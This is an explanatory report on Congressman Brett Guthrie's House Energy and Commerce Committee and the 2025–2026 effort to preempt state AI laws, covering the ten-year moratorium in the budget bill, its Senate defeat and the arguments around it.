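# Brett Guthrie and federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025–2026

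## Brett Guthrie, his committee and the meaning of preemption

Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, has chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce since January 3, 2025. In May 2025 his committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which both sides came to call the moratorium, to the Republican budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1. Guthrie kept arguing for a national standard, meaning one set of federal AI rules in place of differing state rules. As of December 2026, Congress has enacted neither the moratorium nor a national standard. Democrats won the House in November, so Guthrie has about a month left as chair. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) describes Democrats preparing to take over the committee.

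Guthrie, born in 1964, graduated from West Point, served as an artillery officer in the 101st Airborne Division and became a vice president of Trace Die Cast, a car-parts supplier in Bowling Green. He spent ten years in the Kentucky Senate before entering the U.S. House in 2009. Little in that record suggests he specialized in technology. He ran the Health Subcommittee in the Congress before he became chair of the full committee. He succeeded Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, whose attempt to pass a national privacy law had failed the previous summer.

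### The committee and its chair

The House Energy and Commerce Committee describes its jurisdiction as the broadest of any authorizing committee in Congress. Authorizing committees write laws and set up programs but leave yearly funding to other committees. The committee's jurisdiction covers interstate commerce, telephone and internet communications, energy, and much of health care, including Medicaid. AI is not listed separately, and the committee's *A Resolution Offered by Rep. Guthrie* (2025), which divided the work among six subcommittees, does not mention it. The resolution assigns "technology generally" to the Subcommittee on Communications and Technology. It assigns consumer protection, consumer privacy and the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer regulator, to the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade.

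Either subcommittee could formally claim AI, but Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, chaired by Gus Bilirakis of Florida, has handled much of the committee's work on it. Bilirakis led a hearing on AI regulation in May 2025 and warned that heavy-handed rules could keep the next great American company from succeeding, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America's AI Opportunity*. At a 2026 markup, a meeting where members amend bills and vote on whether to advance them, the subcommittee forwarded an Open-Source AI Leadership Act to the full committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported.

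In June 2025, the trade news site Broadband Breakfast reported that Guthrie based his own claim to the subject on the Commerce Clause, the part of the Constitution that lets Congress regulate trade among the states. That claim is broad, since nearly everything sold online crosses a state line, and other committees have a stake too. When House Republicans promised in March 2026 to act on a White House AI framework, the chairs of the Judiciary and Science committees signed the statement alongside Guthrie (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026).

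A chair's power is mostly power over the calendar and the text. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) sets out the minimum rules:

- The chair announces a hearing at least a week ahead.
- Notice of a markup must go out so that the meeting starts no earlier than the third day after it.
- The chair must publish the text for a markup at least 24 hours before members take it up.

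The committee can shorten the notice periods by a vote, or the chair can do so with the senior minority member's agreement. Within those limits, a chair can move quickly. Guthrie announced the markup of the budget text the week before, but the staff memorandum containing the moratorium came out on Sunday, May 11, 2025, two days before the Tuesday afternoon meeting, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*.

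A chair cannot pass anything alone. Energy and Commerce has 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats, and House rules forbid members to vote by proxy. With every member present and every Democrat opposed, Guthrie could lose two Republicans and still win. Losing a third would produce a tie, and a tied motion fails. A chair also cannot block a bill indefinitely if a majority of the committee wants to consider it. Three members may ask in writing for a special meeting on a particular measure, and if the chair does not schedule one, a majority of the committee can set the date. Four Republicans joining all the Democrats would have been enough to do this.

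The chair has no formal power over a bill once it leaves his committee. House majority leaders largely decide which bills get floor time. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. A bill that passes the House must also pass the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, before it goes to the president.

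### Preemption with a federal rule, and without one

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Under federal preemption, a state law loses its force when it conflicts with federal law or when Congress bars states from regulating its subject. For example, federal law prescribes the nutrition panel on a cereal box and forbids states to require a different one. A state could pass a law requiring calories to be listed by another serving size but could not enforce it, and shoppers would still get the federal label.

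If a law kept the prohibition on the states but dropped the federal panel, the legal mechanism would be the same, but no government would require the label any more.

The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without putting new federal duties on AI companies or requiring Congress to create any later. General federal laws, such as those against fraud and hiring discrimination, would still have applied. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the measure, wrote that it would leave only Congress able to place safeguards on AI for the next decade, even though states had been quicker to respond.

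Supporters saw the ban as a way to buy time. Radio Ink's *Guthrie Vows to Revive AI Law Freeze Despite Senate Rejection* described Guthrie's aim as keeping states from regulating AI independently while Congress develops a federal framework. On this view, the ban is the first step in an ordinary replacement of state rules with federal ones. The strength of that argument depends on how likely Congress is to pass the federal rules, and a ten-year ban could leave states waiting a long time for them.

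A later House proposal combined federal rules with preemption in one bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Its sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who both sit on Guthrie's committee. The ban may cover more than the federal rules do. For example, a state law about disclosing training data might count as targeting development and be preempted, even if the federal duties on catastrophic risk included nothing to replace it.

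Having a federal rule does not by itself settle the argument. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak and wants the standard to include independent testing, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Congress could also take the milder option of setting a federal minimum and letting states go further, as federal health-privacy rules do. Supporters of a single standard tend to dislike this option because companies would still have to follow differing state laws.

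Outside AI, Energy and Commerce members fairly routinely propose preemption that substitutes a federal standard for state ones. At the 2026 markup that included the open-source AI bill, Gabe Evans of Colorado defended a national framework for recycled-content claims by pointing to "a patchwork of different definitions" and potentially 50 standards. In September 2026 Guthrie backed a bill on federal authority over the railways as a way of "preventing one state from being able to dictate policy" for the rest. He also used "patchwork," the standard word for this complaint, when discussing AI.

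### State AI law in spring 2025

The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) reported that lawmakers in 45 states had considered nearly 600 draft AI bills that year, citing a count by the Transparency Coalition, which tracks state AI bills and favors regulating the technology. Any such total depends on what counts as an AI bill. A bill on faked election videos, or one that only sets up a study commission, may or may not be included. Most state bills never become law, so a count of drafts is a much better measure of legislators' interest than of the patchwork of rules companies have to obey.

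The enacted laws were fewer and varied widely. Colorado's, signed in May 2024, was the broadest. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by the system. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the music industry strongly supported, protects people's voices from unauthorized AI imitation. Utah required businesses to tell customers who asked that they were dealing with generative AI. Tennessee and Utah both had Republican governors and legislatures, so a federal ban on enforcement would affect Republican states as well as Democratic ones.

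Zweifel-Keegan observed in *Policy analysis* that the House text appeared just as state legislative sessions were nearing their end, with more AI laws enacted.

Colorado's law became the standard example of what preemption was meant to stop, though in spring 2025 no company had to comply with it yet. It was originally due to take effect in February 2026, and the legislature later delayed it to that June. Before then, a lawsuit halted enforcement without any act of Congress. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later, according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days after that the court blocked it altogether. State lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement, which Jung expected the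 governor to sign.

### The privacy bills that came first

Energy and Commerce had already spent years arguing over preemption in privacy law. The United States has no general consumer privacy law, and states, especially California, have written their own. In July 2022 the committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill never got a floor vote, in large part because California Democrats, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, thought it would weaken their state's protections.

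McMorris Rodgers tried again in April 2024, when she and Cantwell released the American Privacy Rights Act. It would have replaced most general state privacy laws with one federal standard and let individuals sue companies that broke it. California officials objected to losing the right to set stricter rules than the federal ones, and House Republican leaders objected to the lawsuits, among other things. A subcommittee forwarded a version in May, but on June 27 McMorris Rodgers called off the full committee's markup shortly before it was due to begin. She couldn't get the bill through her own committee, even though she had all the powers Guthrie would later have.

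That failure mattered for AI because many members thought Congress had to pass a privacy law first. AI systems rely on personal data, and at a hearing in the 2023–24 Congress, Bilirakis and others argued that a federal privacy standard should precede any comprehensive AI rules. The government-technology site MeriTalk described this view as a bipartisan consensus. If Congress had followed that order, it would not have preempted state AI laws until it had passed a privacy law.

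Guthrie restarted the privacy effort early. On February 12, 2025, he announced a working group of nine Republicans, led by John Joyce of Pennsylvania. The other members were Morgan Griffith, Troy Balderson, Jay Obernolte, Russell Fry, Nick Langworthy, Tom Kean, Craig Goldman and Julie Fedorchak. Later that month the group asked for public comments, including on how a federal privacy law should account for state AI rules, such as those on automated decisions. Three months before the moratorium appeared, Guthrie's committee was therefore already considering how a federal statute might have to deal with state AI law, through slow consultation intended to produce a federal standard. The privacy effort continued in 2026, when Bilirakis held a hearing on a new bill, the SECURE Data Act. He described it in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Establishing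 a Federal Data Privacy Law* as a "strong national privacy and data security standard".

### Budget reconciliation and the Byrd rule

The moratorium took a much faster route through budget reconciliation, a procedure for bills that change federal spending, taxes or the debt limit. The House and Senate first agree on a budget resolution, in which they instruct particular committees to raise or save set amounts. Each committee writes its piece, and the budget committees combine the pieces into one bill. The Senate limits debate on that bill, so its supporters do not need 60 votes to end debate and can pass it with a simple majority. In 2025 Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so they could pass a reconciliation bill without Democratic votes, while an ordinary AI bill would have needed at least seven.

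The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, limits this shortcut. It lets any senator object that a provision is extraneous, most often because it does not change spending or revenue, or because its budget effect is "merely incidental" to the policy it makes. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is sound. If it is, the provision drops out of the bill unless 60 senators vote to keep it. Drafters therefore try to tie a policy to money, for instance by making it a condition of a federal grant.

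The Byrd rule applies in the Senate, so a House committee can approve provisions that may later be removed there. A ban on enforcing state AI laws was an obvious target because, on its face, it neither spends nor raises federal money. A full national standard would probably have fared worse, because it would have needed definitions, duties for companies and an agency to enforce them, each open to the same objection. A ban takes only a sentence or two, which a drafter can attach to a grant program.

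## The moratorium in the budget bill, from draft text to the 99–1 vote

The House Energy and Commerce Committee attached the moratorium to funding for federal technology. Section 43201 of its *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to spend by September 30, 2035, on replacing old business systems with commercial AI, adopting AI models that made its work more efficient, and improving the cybersecurity of federal systems. Under the moratorium in subsection (c), no state or local government could "enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after the bill became law.

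### What the text would have stopped

The definitions were broad. An AI system meant any software, hardware, tool or utility that used AI even in part. An automated decision system could use ordinary statistics or data analytics if it produced a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making." Credit scoring fits that definition, and a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants might.

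The text would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but legislatures could still have passed new ones, and existing ones would have remained law. Some reports described the ban more broadly. IT Brew's *How House Republicans are trying to modernize the Commerce Department* (2025) said the bill would end all state AI laws for a decade, and Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* described a pause on both enactment and enforcement. The difference would have mattered little to a company deciding whether to comply during the ban. It would have mattered once the ten years passed or Congress lifted the ban, because states could have started enforcing the dormant laws without passing them again. The text did not settle whether states could then punish violations committed during the ban.

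A "rule of construction," an instruction on how to read the ban, described the laws that states could still enforce:

- laws whose main purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to deploy;
- laws whose main purpose and effect is to streamline licensing, zoning, procurement and similar procedures so that people adopt AI more easily;
- laws that put no substantive requirement on AI, unless the requirement comes from federal law, or from a general law that treats comparable non-AI systems the same way;
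- laws that charge no fee or bond, unless it is cost-based and the same for comparable systems.

The drafters joined these items with "and," so on a literal reading a law would have to meet all four descriptions to escape the ban, and hardly any would. Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of the privacy professionals' association, read the list more loosely and thought technology-neutral laws on civil rights, consumer protection and privacy would probably survive. His reading is likely closer to what the drafters meant, because an exception for general laws would have little point if it covered only those written to promote AI.

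The U.S. Congress' *Comparative Print* shows that the House changed the section before passing it. The ban now covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had entered interstate commerce, and a new exception let states enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. The drafters also joined the first two exceptions with an "or" but kept the "and" between that combined purpose test and the other conditions, which made the literal reading harder to dismiss. The full wording is in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents.

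The moratorium would clearly have covered Colorado's 2024 law, which imposes a duty of reasonable care and requires notice when businesses use AI in important decisions. Both duties regulate AI systems, and neither promotes AI or streamlines a procedure. Because they are substantive requirements aimed at AI in particular, the protection for general laws would not have applied. The criminal-penalty exception would not have applied either, since the state attorney general enforces the law through civil actions. Colorado could have kept its law and even amended it, but could not have enforced it.

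The state's older civil-rights laws would have fared better under the moratorium. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks those laws whether a person or a program screens them. On Zweifel-Keegan's reading, Colorado could still have sued that employer, but it would have lost its requirement to take care to prevent harm.

It is harder to tell whether the moratorium covers a general consumer protection law. Suppose a company advertises an AI tutoring app with false claims about students' grades, and a state sues under its ordinary law against deceptive advertising. That law is most naturally read as regulating advertising, so the moratorium would not apply. A critical paper from the Senate Commerce Committee read the moratorium more broadly, arguing that the Supreme Court treats "regulating" as including judge-made law, product liability claims and statutes with civil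 remedies. If a court agreed, the state would need an exception. The one for general laws fits well, because the state would treat false claims about a non-AI tutoring program the same way, but the company could argue that the law fails the purpose test because legislators did not write it to promote AI.

The state would probably have won that case, though the company would have had an argument to make. What counts as "comparable" would also be unclear for a product with no obvious non-AI equivalent, such as a chatbot sold as a companion. If the state's advertising law also carried criminal penalties, the House-passed text would have let the state enforce those provisions. LawAI, a legal research institute, acknowledged the debate over the House version's exact scope but thought the text would have stopped enforcement of virtually any law regulating AI.

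Most of the 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws had special provisions on automated decisions, by Zweifel-Keegan's count. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing those provisions, but not the rest of their privacy laws. Its effect on laws about fingerprints and face scans, such as Illinois's, was less clear.

Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, also raised a constitutional doubt. He told Bracy, an editor at the same association, that the ban was in tension with *Murphy v. NCAA*, the 2018 case in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not order states to keep sports betting illegal. Tene objected that Congress was blocking state regulation of an extremely broad technology without regulating it federally. The later reference to interstate commerce might have strengthened the ban's basis in Congress's power over trade, but it added no federal rules.

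### Where the idea came from, and Guthrie's part

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" moratorium in May 2024. Hendrix (2025) notes in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* that Thierer's model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access. Thierer wanted to limit burdensome new federal AI mandates as well as state laws, while the House text restrained only the states. In May 2025 Thierer defended a moratorium on "NEW state regulatory enactments," but section 43201 would also have stopped enforcement of laws already passed.

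R Street proposed the idea to the Energy and Commerce Committee in its comments on the committee's privacy legislation inquiry. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised it at a hearing the week before the House markup, asking four technology executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant but liked the idea of a single light-touch federal approach. Cruz also described the 1998 internet tax moratorium as lasting ten years, but it originally ran for three, which makes it a weaker precedent for a ten-year ban.

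Zweifel-Keegan concluded that lawmakers in the two chambers had been coordinating, which the timing makes plausible. Asked about it after the markup, Cruz did not deny it, saying only that there were "ongoing discussions", according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*. This evidence does not establish who wrote section 43201.

Guthrie's documented role was that of committee chair. Notice of the markup went out at his direction, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Announces Full Committee Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025). He released the text and presided over the meeting. On May 14 he told Privacy Daily that the moratorium language originated with Jay Obernolte and members of the House AI Task Force, a bipartisan group that Obernolte had co-led. That is the best available evidence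 on authorship, but it does not identify a drafter, and "originated" could refer to the idea or the wording. Guthrie could have left the moratorium out of the text he released, so he shares responsibility for it regardless of who drafted it.

### Tying the ban to a purchase

Congress had told the House Energy and Commerce Committee to reduce the deficit by at least $880 billion over ten years, according to the committee's staff memorandum, *Full Committee Markup on May 13, 2025* (2025). A new $500 million purchase did not help meet that target, but it gave the ban the connection to federal spending that the ban needed to survive the Byrd rule in the Senate.

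The argument was that the ban would help the Commerce Department modernize, because the department would be buying commercial AI and a patchwork of state laws would slow the spread of that technology. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, reported that Obernolte said at the markup that the moratorium was needed to "safeguard" the $500 million.

Zweifel-Keegan expected critics to call the link between the ban and the Commerce Department's funding contrived, and they had a good case. The ban covered AI used by private employers, landlords and hospitals, even if the department never bought the same product. States generally cannot regulate a federal agency's own operations anyway. Half a billion dollars for one department looks "merely incidental," in the Byrd rule's phrase, to a nationwide ban.

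Before the House vote, the drafters moved the deadline for spending the money from September 2035 to September 2034, perhaps to fit the budget period. A ten-year ban starting in July 2025 would then have continued past the deadline for the purchase it was supposed to protect.

The bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures warned the committee on the day the markup began that the moratorium might violate the Byrd rule. Some sympathetic Republicans had doubts too. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told Fortune (2025) that the country could not have "a patchwork of 50 states," but was unsure the House ban could get through Senate procedure.

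### The markup and the House vote

The markup started at 2 p.m. on May 13 and ran for about 26 hours. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, which he called an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech." Scott Peters of California, also a Democrat, thought preemption might be appropriate for AI but opposed a moratorium this long, according to *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025), a summary of the debate.

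Obernolte led the defense. He agreed that AI needed regulation, wanted Congress to do it, and said "No one wants this to go on for ten years." He described the ban as lasting only until Congress passed a preemptive federal law. But the text set a fixed ten-year term with no such trigger, so a later Congress would have had to end the ban itself. Obernolte also cited support from Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's AI law, though Polis's spokesman had said the governor preferred two to four years.

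Pallone's amendment failed, 24 votes to 29. The committee then approved the whole communications section of the budget text, 29 to 24 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Full Committee Markup*, 2025). The widely reported "29–24" comes from this second vote. Inside Global Tech reported it as the vote that passed the moratorium, while Axios (2025) correctly reported it as the vote on the communications section. That section also contained radio spectrum auctions, which Pallone said would raise an estimated $88 billion.

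The vote on Pallone's amendment is therefore better evidence of where members stood on the ban, since the amendment dealt only with the ban. But the committee passed its energy and environment texts by the same 29–24 margin, so members may simply have been voting to keep the Republican package together.

The full House never voted on the moratorium separately. On May 21 the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debate, voted 8 to 4 against allowing an amendment by Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to remove the moratorium. The committee's *House Report 119-113* (2025) lists Morgan Griffith and Nick Langworthy, two members of Guthrie's privacy working group, among the eight. The committee sent the bill to the floor under a closed rule, which barred members from offering amendments there. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. Republicans who opposed the moratorium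 could vote against it only by voting against their party's tax and spending bill.

### The Senate versions and the 99–1 vote

Cruz replaced the House's approach before the Senate voted on it. His committee's June 5 version made a ten-year pause in AI regulation a condition of federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which helps states extend internet service. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) contrasted this condition with the House's direct ban on enforcing state AI laws. Under Cruz's version, a state could still enforce its AI laws if it gave up the money.

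Accounts differed on how much money was at stake. Inside Privacy, another Covington blog, described a condition on additional BEAD funding. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that even the revised language of late June put the program's full $42 billion at risk. With that much at risk, a state with large rural areas would have had almost no choice but to accept the condition.

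The Senate parliamentarian decided by June 21 that the funding condition complied with the Byrd rule, according to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). Cruz had replaced the direct ban with a condition on a grant that states could accept or refuse, so the ruling did not confirm the House's argument about Commerce Department computers.

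The moratorium still faced political opposition after it cleared the procedural hurdle. In a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also opposed it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, threatened to oppose the final bill if the AI language stayed in.

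Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the measure from the start. Their compromise cut the pause to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. The likeness exemption mattered for Tennessee's ELVIS Act on voice imitation. The revised text kept the broadband condition and still restricted state laws that burdened AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned that it could produce extensive litigation and a different kind of patchwork.

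Blackburn abandoned the deal less than a day after making it. In a statement quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she objected that the language could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives." She wanted Congress to pass preemptive federal laws on children's safety and privacy, and to leave state protections in place until then.

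Early on July 1, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments, Blackburn joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to strip the moratorium from the bill. The amendment passed 99 to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote against it.

The margin badly overstates the opposition. Cruz, the measure's main Senate sponsor, urged colleagues to remove it and voted to do so himself, blaming "outside interests" for the collapse of the deal. Moreno, who had argued in May for a single federal standard, also voted to remove it. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had little to gain by casting a losing vote for an unpopular provision. Although it opposed the moratorium, the Center for American Progress (2025) also denied that almost all senators were against a ban on state AI laws. It attributed the lopsided vote to the way the drafters had shaped the proposal to fit the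 reconciliation rules.

A rough count suggests a much closer fight than the 99–1 vote. An amendment of this kind needs a simple majority. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, and Andrews put Blackburn among four Republicans who had been vocal opponents from the beginning. If they all voted that way, there were 51 votes to remove the provision. If Blackburn had still supported the compromise, there would have been 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. This is only an estimate, because the revised text could have won or lost other senators.

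Later on July 1, the Senate passed the budget bill without the moratorium, with Vice President JD Vance breaking a 50–50 tie. House leaders did not try to restore the ban, which would have sent the bill back to the Senate. The House Rules Committee (2025) instead set up a vote on accepting the Senate's version. The House approved it 218 to 214 on July 3, with Guthrie and all but two Republicans in favor, and President Trump signed it the next day.

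## Guthrie's stated case for the moratorium and a national standard

Well before the moratorium appeared, Guthrie was warning that regulation could end the United States' lead in AI. At a Washington Post event on March 25, 2025, he said the country had to "make sure that we win the battle against China" and should not "regulate like Europe or California regulates." In a Washington Times article the next day, he urged federal and state lawmakers to avoid "duplicative and burdensome new regulations," though he called protections against malicious deepfakes and other harmful uses paramount. On April 3, Thierer (2025) quoted both remarks to Guthrie's committee in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* and asked the committee to pause state AI rules.

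On April 9 Guthrie chaired a full House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on AI and energy, published as *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). He told members that the idea for the hearing came from a talk by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, about a book Schmidt had written with Henry Kissinger. Guthrie summed up Schmidt's message as the United States versus China.

### The argument in four steps

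Between April and late June, Guthrie made this case:

1. The United States must beat China in AI. He compared the stakes to the dollar's place as the world's reserve currency.
2. Winning takes brain power, capital, energy and the right regulation. The country already has the brain power and the capital, so Congress should work on energy and regulation.
3. AI is interstate commerce, so Congress should set one standard for the whole country.
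4. States should hold off while Congress writes it.

In his prepared *Opening Statement* for April 9, Guthrie (2025) said the list of needs came from people in the industry. He repeated the list on June 24 at a lunch held by the Media Institute, a communications-policy group, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025).

In the April text, however, his example of bad regulation was Europe, and he did not mention state laws. Much of the speech was about electricity, and he repeated a claim that one Microsoft data center can use as much power as Seattle. In March he had told an energy hearing that Congress must not discourage building power supply "to win this battle," according to Axios' *AI power demand sets off Hill alarm bells* (2025). A ban on state AI laws would not increase the power supply, so even on Guthrie's account it could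 meet only one of the two needs.

At the May markup, Guthrie tied the ban to the Commerce Department's $500 million AI purchase. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, relayed a Politico report in which he described the ban as "guardrails" protecting that project from state laws. He expanded on this in his statement for the May 21 subcommittee hearing, which John Joyce read aloud. The official transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), records his warning that differing state laws could keep companies from building the tools the department needed, or make those tools more expensive. Press reports of his two June appearances don't mention the purchase. In them, he cites China and the need for a national standard.

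These speeches show how Guthrie wanted to justify the ban in public, but they are poor evidence of his motives and cannot reveal what anyone bargained for in private. Frank Pallone called the measure a giant gift to Big Tech. The digital-rights group EFF pointed to a Politico report that the push in Washington was a direct response to proposed California rules. Guthrie's speeches neither confirm nor rule out that kind of influence. Jay Obernolte replied that large companies could cope with a thousand state laws and that he wanted to protect "two innovators in a garage."

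### Ten years, two parties and no surprise

At a Semafor event on June 11, Guthrie gave ground on the length of the ban. Mueller (2025) reported in *Top Republican casts doubt on future of megabill's 10-year AI regulatory ban* that Guthrie expected the Senate to choose a shorter period and would not "draw a red line" over changes. He wanted "enough time for us to get a bill" with federal AI standards. He said much the same on June 24, and on both occasions he defended a pause without arguing that it had to last ten years.

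Guthrie also wanted the eventual law to be bipartisan. In April he had said that investors struggle when the rules may change every two to four years, and on June 11 he again gave stability as the reason. Speaking about energy permits at the same event, he warned that a law passed without the other party "gets undone" two years later. His warning is also a fair argument against putting the moratorium in a party-line budget bill. A defender could answer that the moratorium was only a stopgap and that the lasting law would need Democratic votes in the Senate anyway, but he was putting those votes at risk. Lori Trahan and Kim Schrier, two committee Democrats who wanted national AI rules, spent part of the May 21 hearing attacking the moratorium as a favor to the technology industry.

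Guthrie was less consistent about whether he had prepared his own party for the moratorium. On June 11 he admitted that "we didn't socialize it" among Republicans as much as he would have liked. Thirteen days later he said it had been in the package from the beginning and should not have surprised anyone. Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it and would have opposed it otherwise. The bill passed the House by one vote, so her opposition could have defeated it.

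His June 24 version has some merit, because the text had been public for eleven days when the House voted and Greene could have read it. But Guthrie did not mention AI in his May 9 statement for the House Energy and Commerce Committee announcing the markup. He described the bill's aims as cutting waste, unleashing American energy and innovation, and strengthening Medicaid. At the markup, Kathy Castor of Florida called the ban a "shocking surprise addition," as Hendrix reported. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, found it perplexing that the subcommittee held its hearing on AI regulation a week after the committee had approved the moratorium. Guthrie's June 11 account is easier to believe, because he gained nothing by admitting it.

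### State laws and the race with China

Guthrie relied mostly on Europe to support his claim that regulation slows developers. After arriving at the May 21 hearing, he cited an unnamed study that put the cost of meeting one requirement of the European Union's AI Act at 330,000 euros. He gave no figure for what any American state law had cost a developer. He worried about companies having to send an algorithm to an agency like the Food and Drug Administration for approval "while China is just turning them out." He said he did not want zero regulation.

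Colorado's law did not fit Guthrie's description. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, told the hearing that the law required basic disclosures and impact assessments. Europe is also weak evidence of what regulation alone does. Marc Bhargava of the venture capital firm General Catalyst, who favored a national framework, thought European rules went too far but also blamed Europe's fragmented markets. Guthrie acknowledged that Europe's privacy law was not the only cause of its slower growth.

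Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, who supported the moratorium, testified that private AI investment in the United States in 2024 was 12 times China's, and that American developers had produced 40 leading models to China's 15. State lawmakers passed more than 130 AI bills that same year, according to The Markup. Those laws had not deterred the investment, though many were too new to have had much effect. Bhargava considered the U.S. technical lead narrow, with many Chinese models 85 to 90 percent of the way to the best American ones. He said models change every three to six months, so even a short delay could matter.

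How much state laws could delay AI companies depends on what the laws require. Guthrie said in his May 21 statement that more than 1,000 AI bills had been introduced since January. Axios (2025) reported on May 27 that 26 states had enacted more than 75 measures that year, by the state legislatures' association's count, on subjects including deepfakes, copyright and whistleblowers. Many states were also copying one another's laws, which makes them easier to follow. Kak estimated that about half of all proposed state AI legislation concerned deepfakes, and a law against fake sexual images has little effect on how fast a company can train its next model.

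Thierer made a stronger argument than the number of bills when he said that a single large state can set the rule for everyone, because a developer cannot easily train a separate model for California. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Legislators introduced similar measures in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts the following year. Obernolte said at the markup that a patchwork was "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI," and that worry is at least plausible for laws of this kind.

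But it supports a narrower ban than the one Guthrie defended. Thierer suggested that Congress should, at a minimum, stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of the largest models. The moratorium also covered hiring software, companion chatbots and tenant screening. State rules on these would seldom slow the developers who compete most directly with China.

### Whether states should wait

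Several Democrats on the committee accepted that AI needed a national law. Darren Soto of Florida agreed that the committee's job was to write one national law, and Trahan said a patchwork of state laws was bad for businesses and consumers. Resistance was stronger outside Congress. State lawmakers from Maryland, Colorado and elsewhere suggested in a joint letter that the ban violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. The National Conference of State Legislatures said the ban infringed on states' authority to make policy in a fast-changing field.

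Congress's power over interstate commerce does not require states to stop regulating AI before Congress passes a law on it. Guthrie wanted states to stop first, while Schrier wanted Congress to pass national protections before dealing with preemption.

On May 21, Guthrie supported his case by noting that the governors of Colorado, Connecticut and California had raised concerns about AI proposals in their own states, and that Virginia's governor had vetoed an AI bill. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had warned of "a complex compliance regime" when he signed his state's AI law, and had asked Congress for a single approach that would preempt state rules. Polis's spokesman told IAPP that the governor generally supported a federal moratorium to give Congress a chance to find a "true 50-state solution."

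Polis had signed a state AI law, so it is hard to dismiss him as speaking for companies that wanted no rules. Yet he wanted a shorter pause, and his support depended on Congress using the time. The vetoes in California and Virginia can also count against Guthrie's case, since governors there blocked AI bills without a federal ban.

### "Something with nothing"

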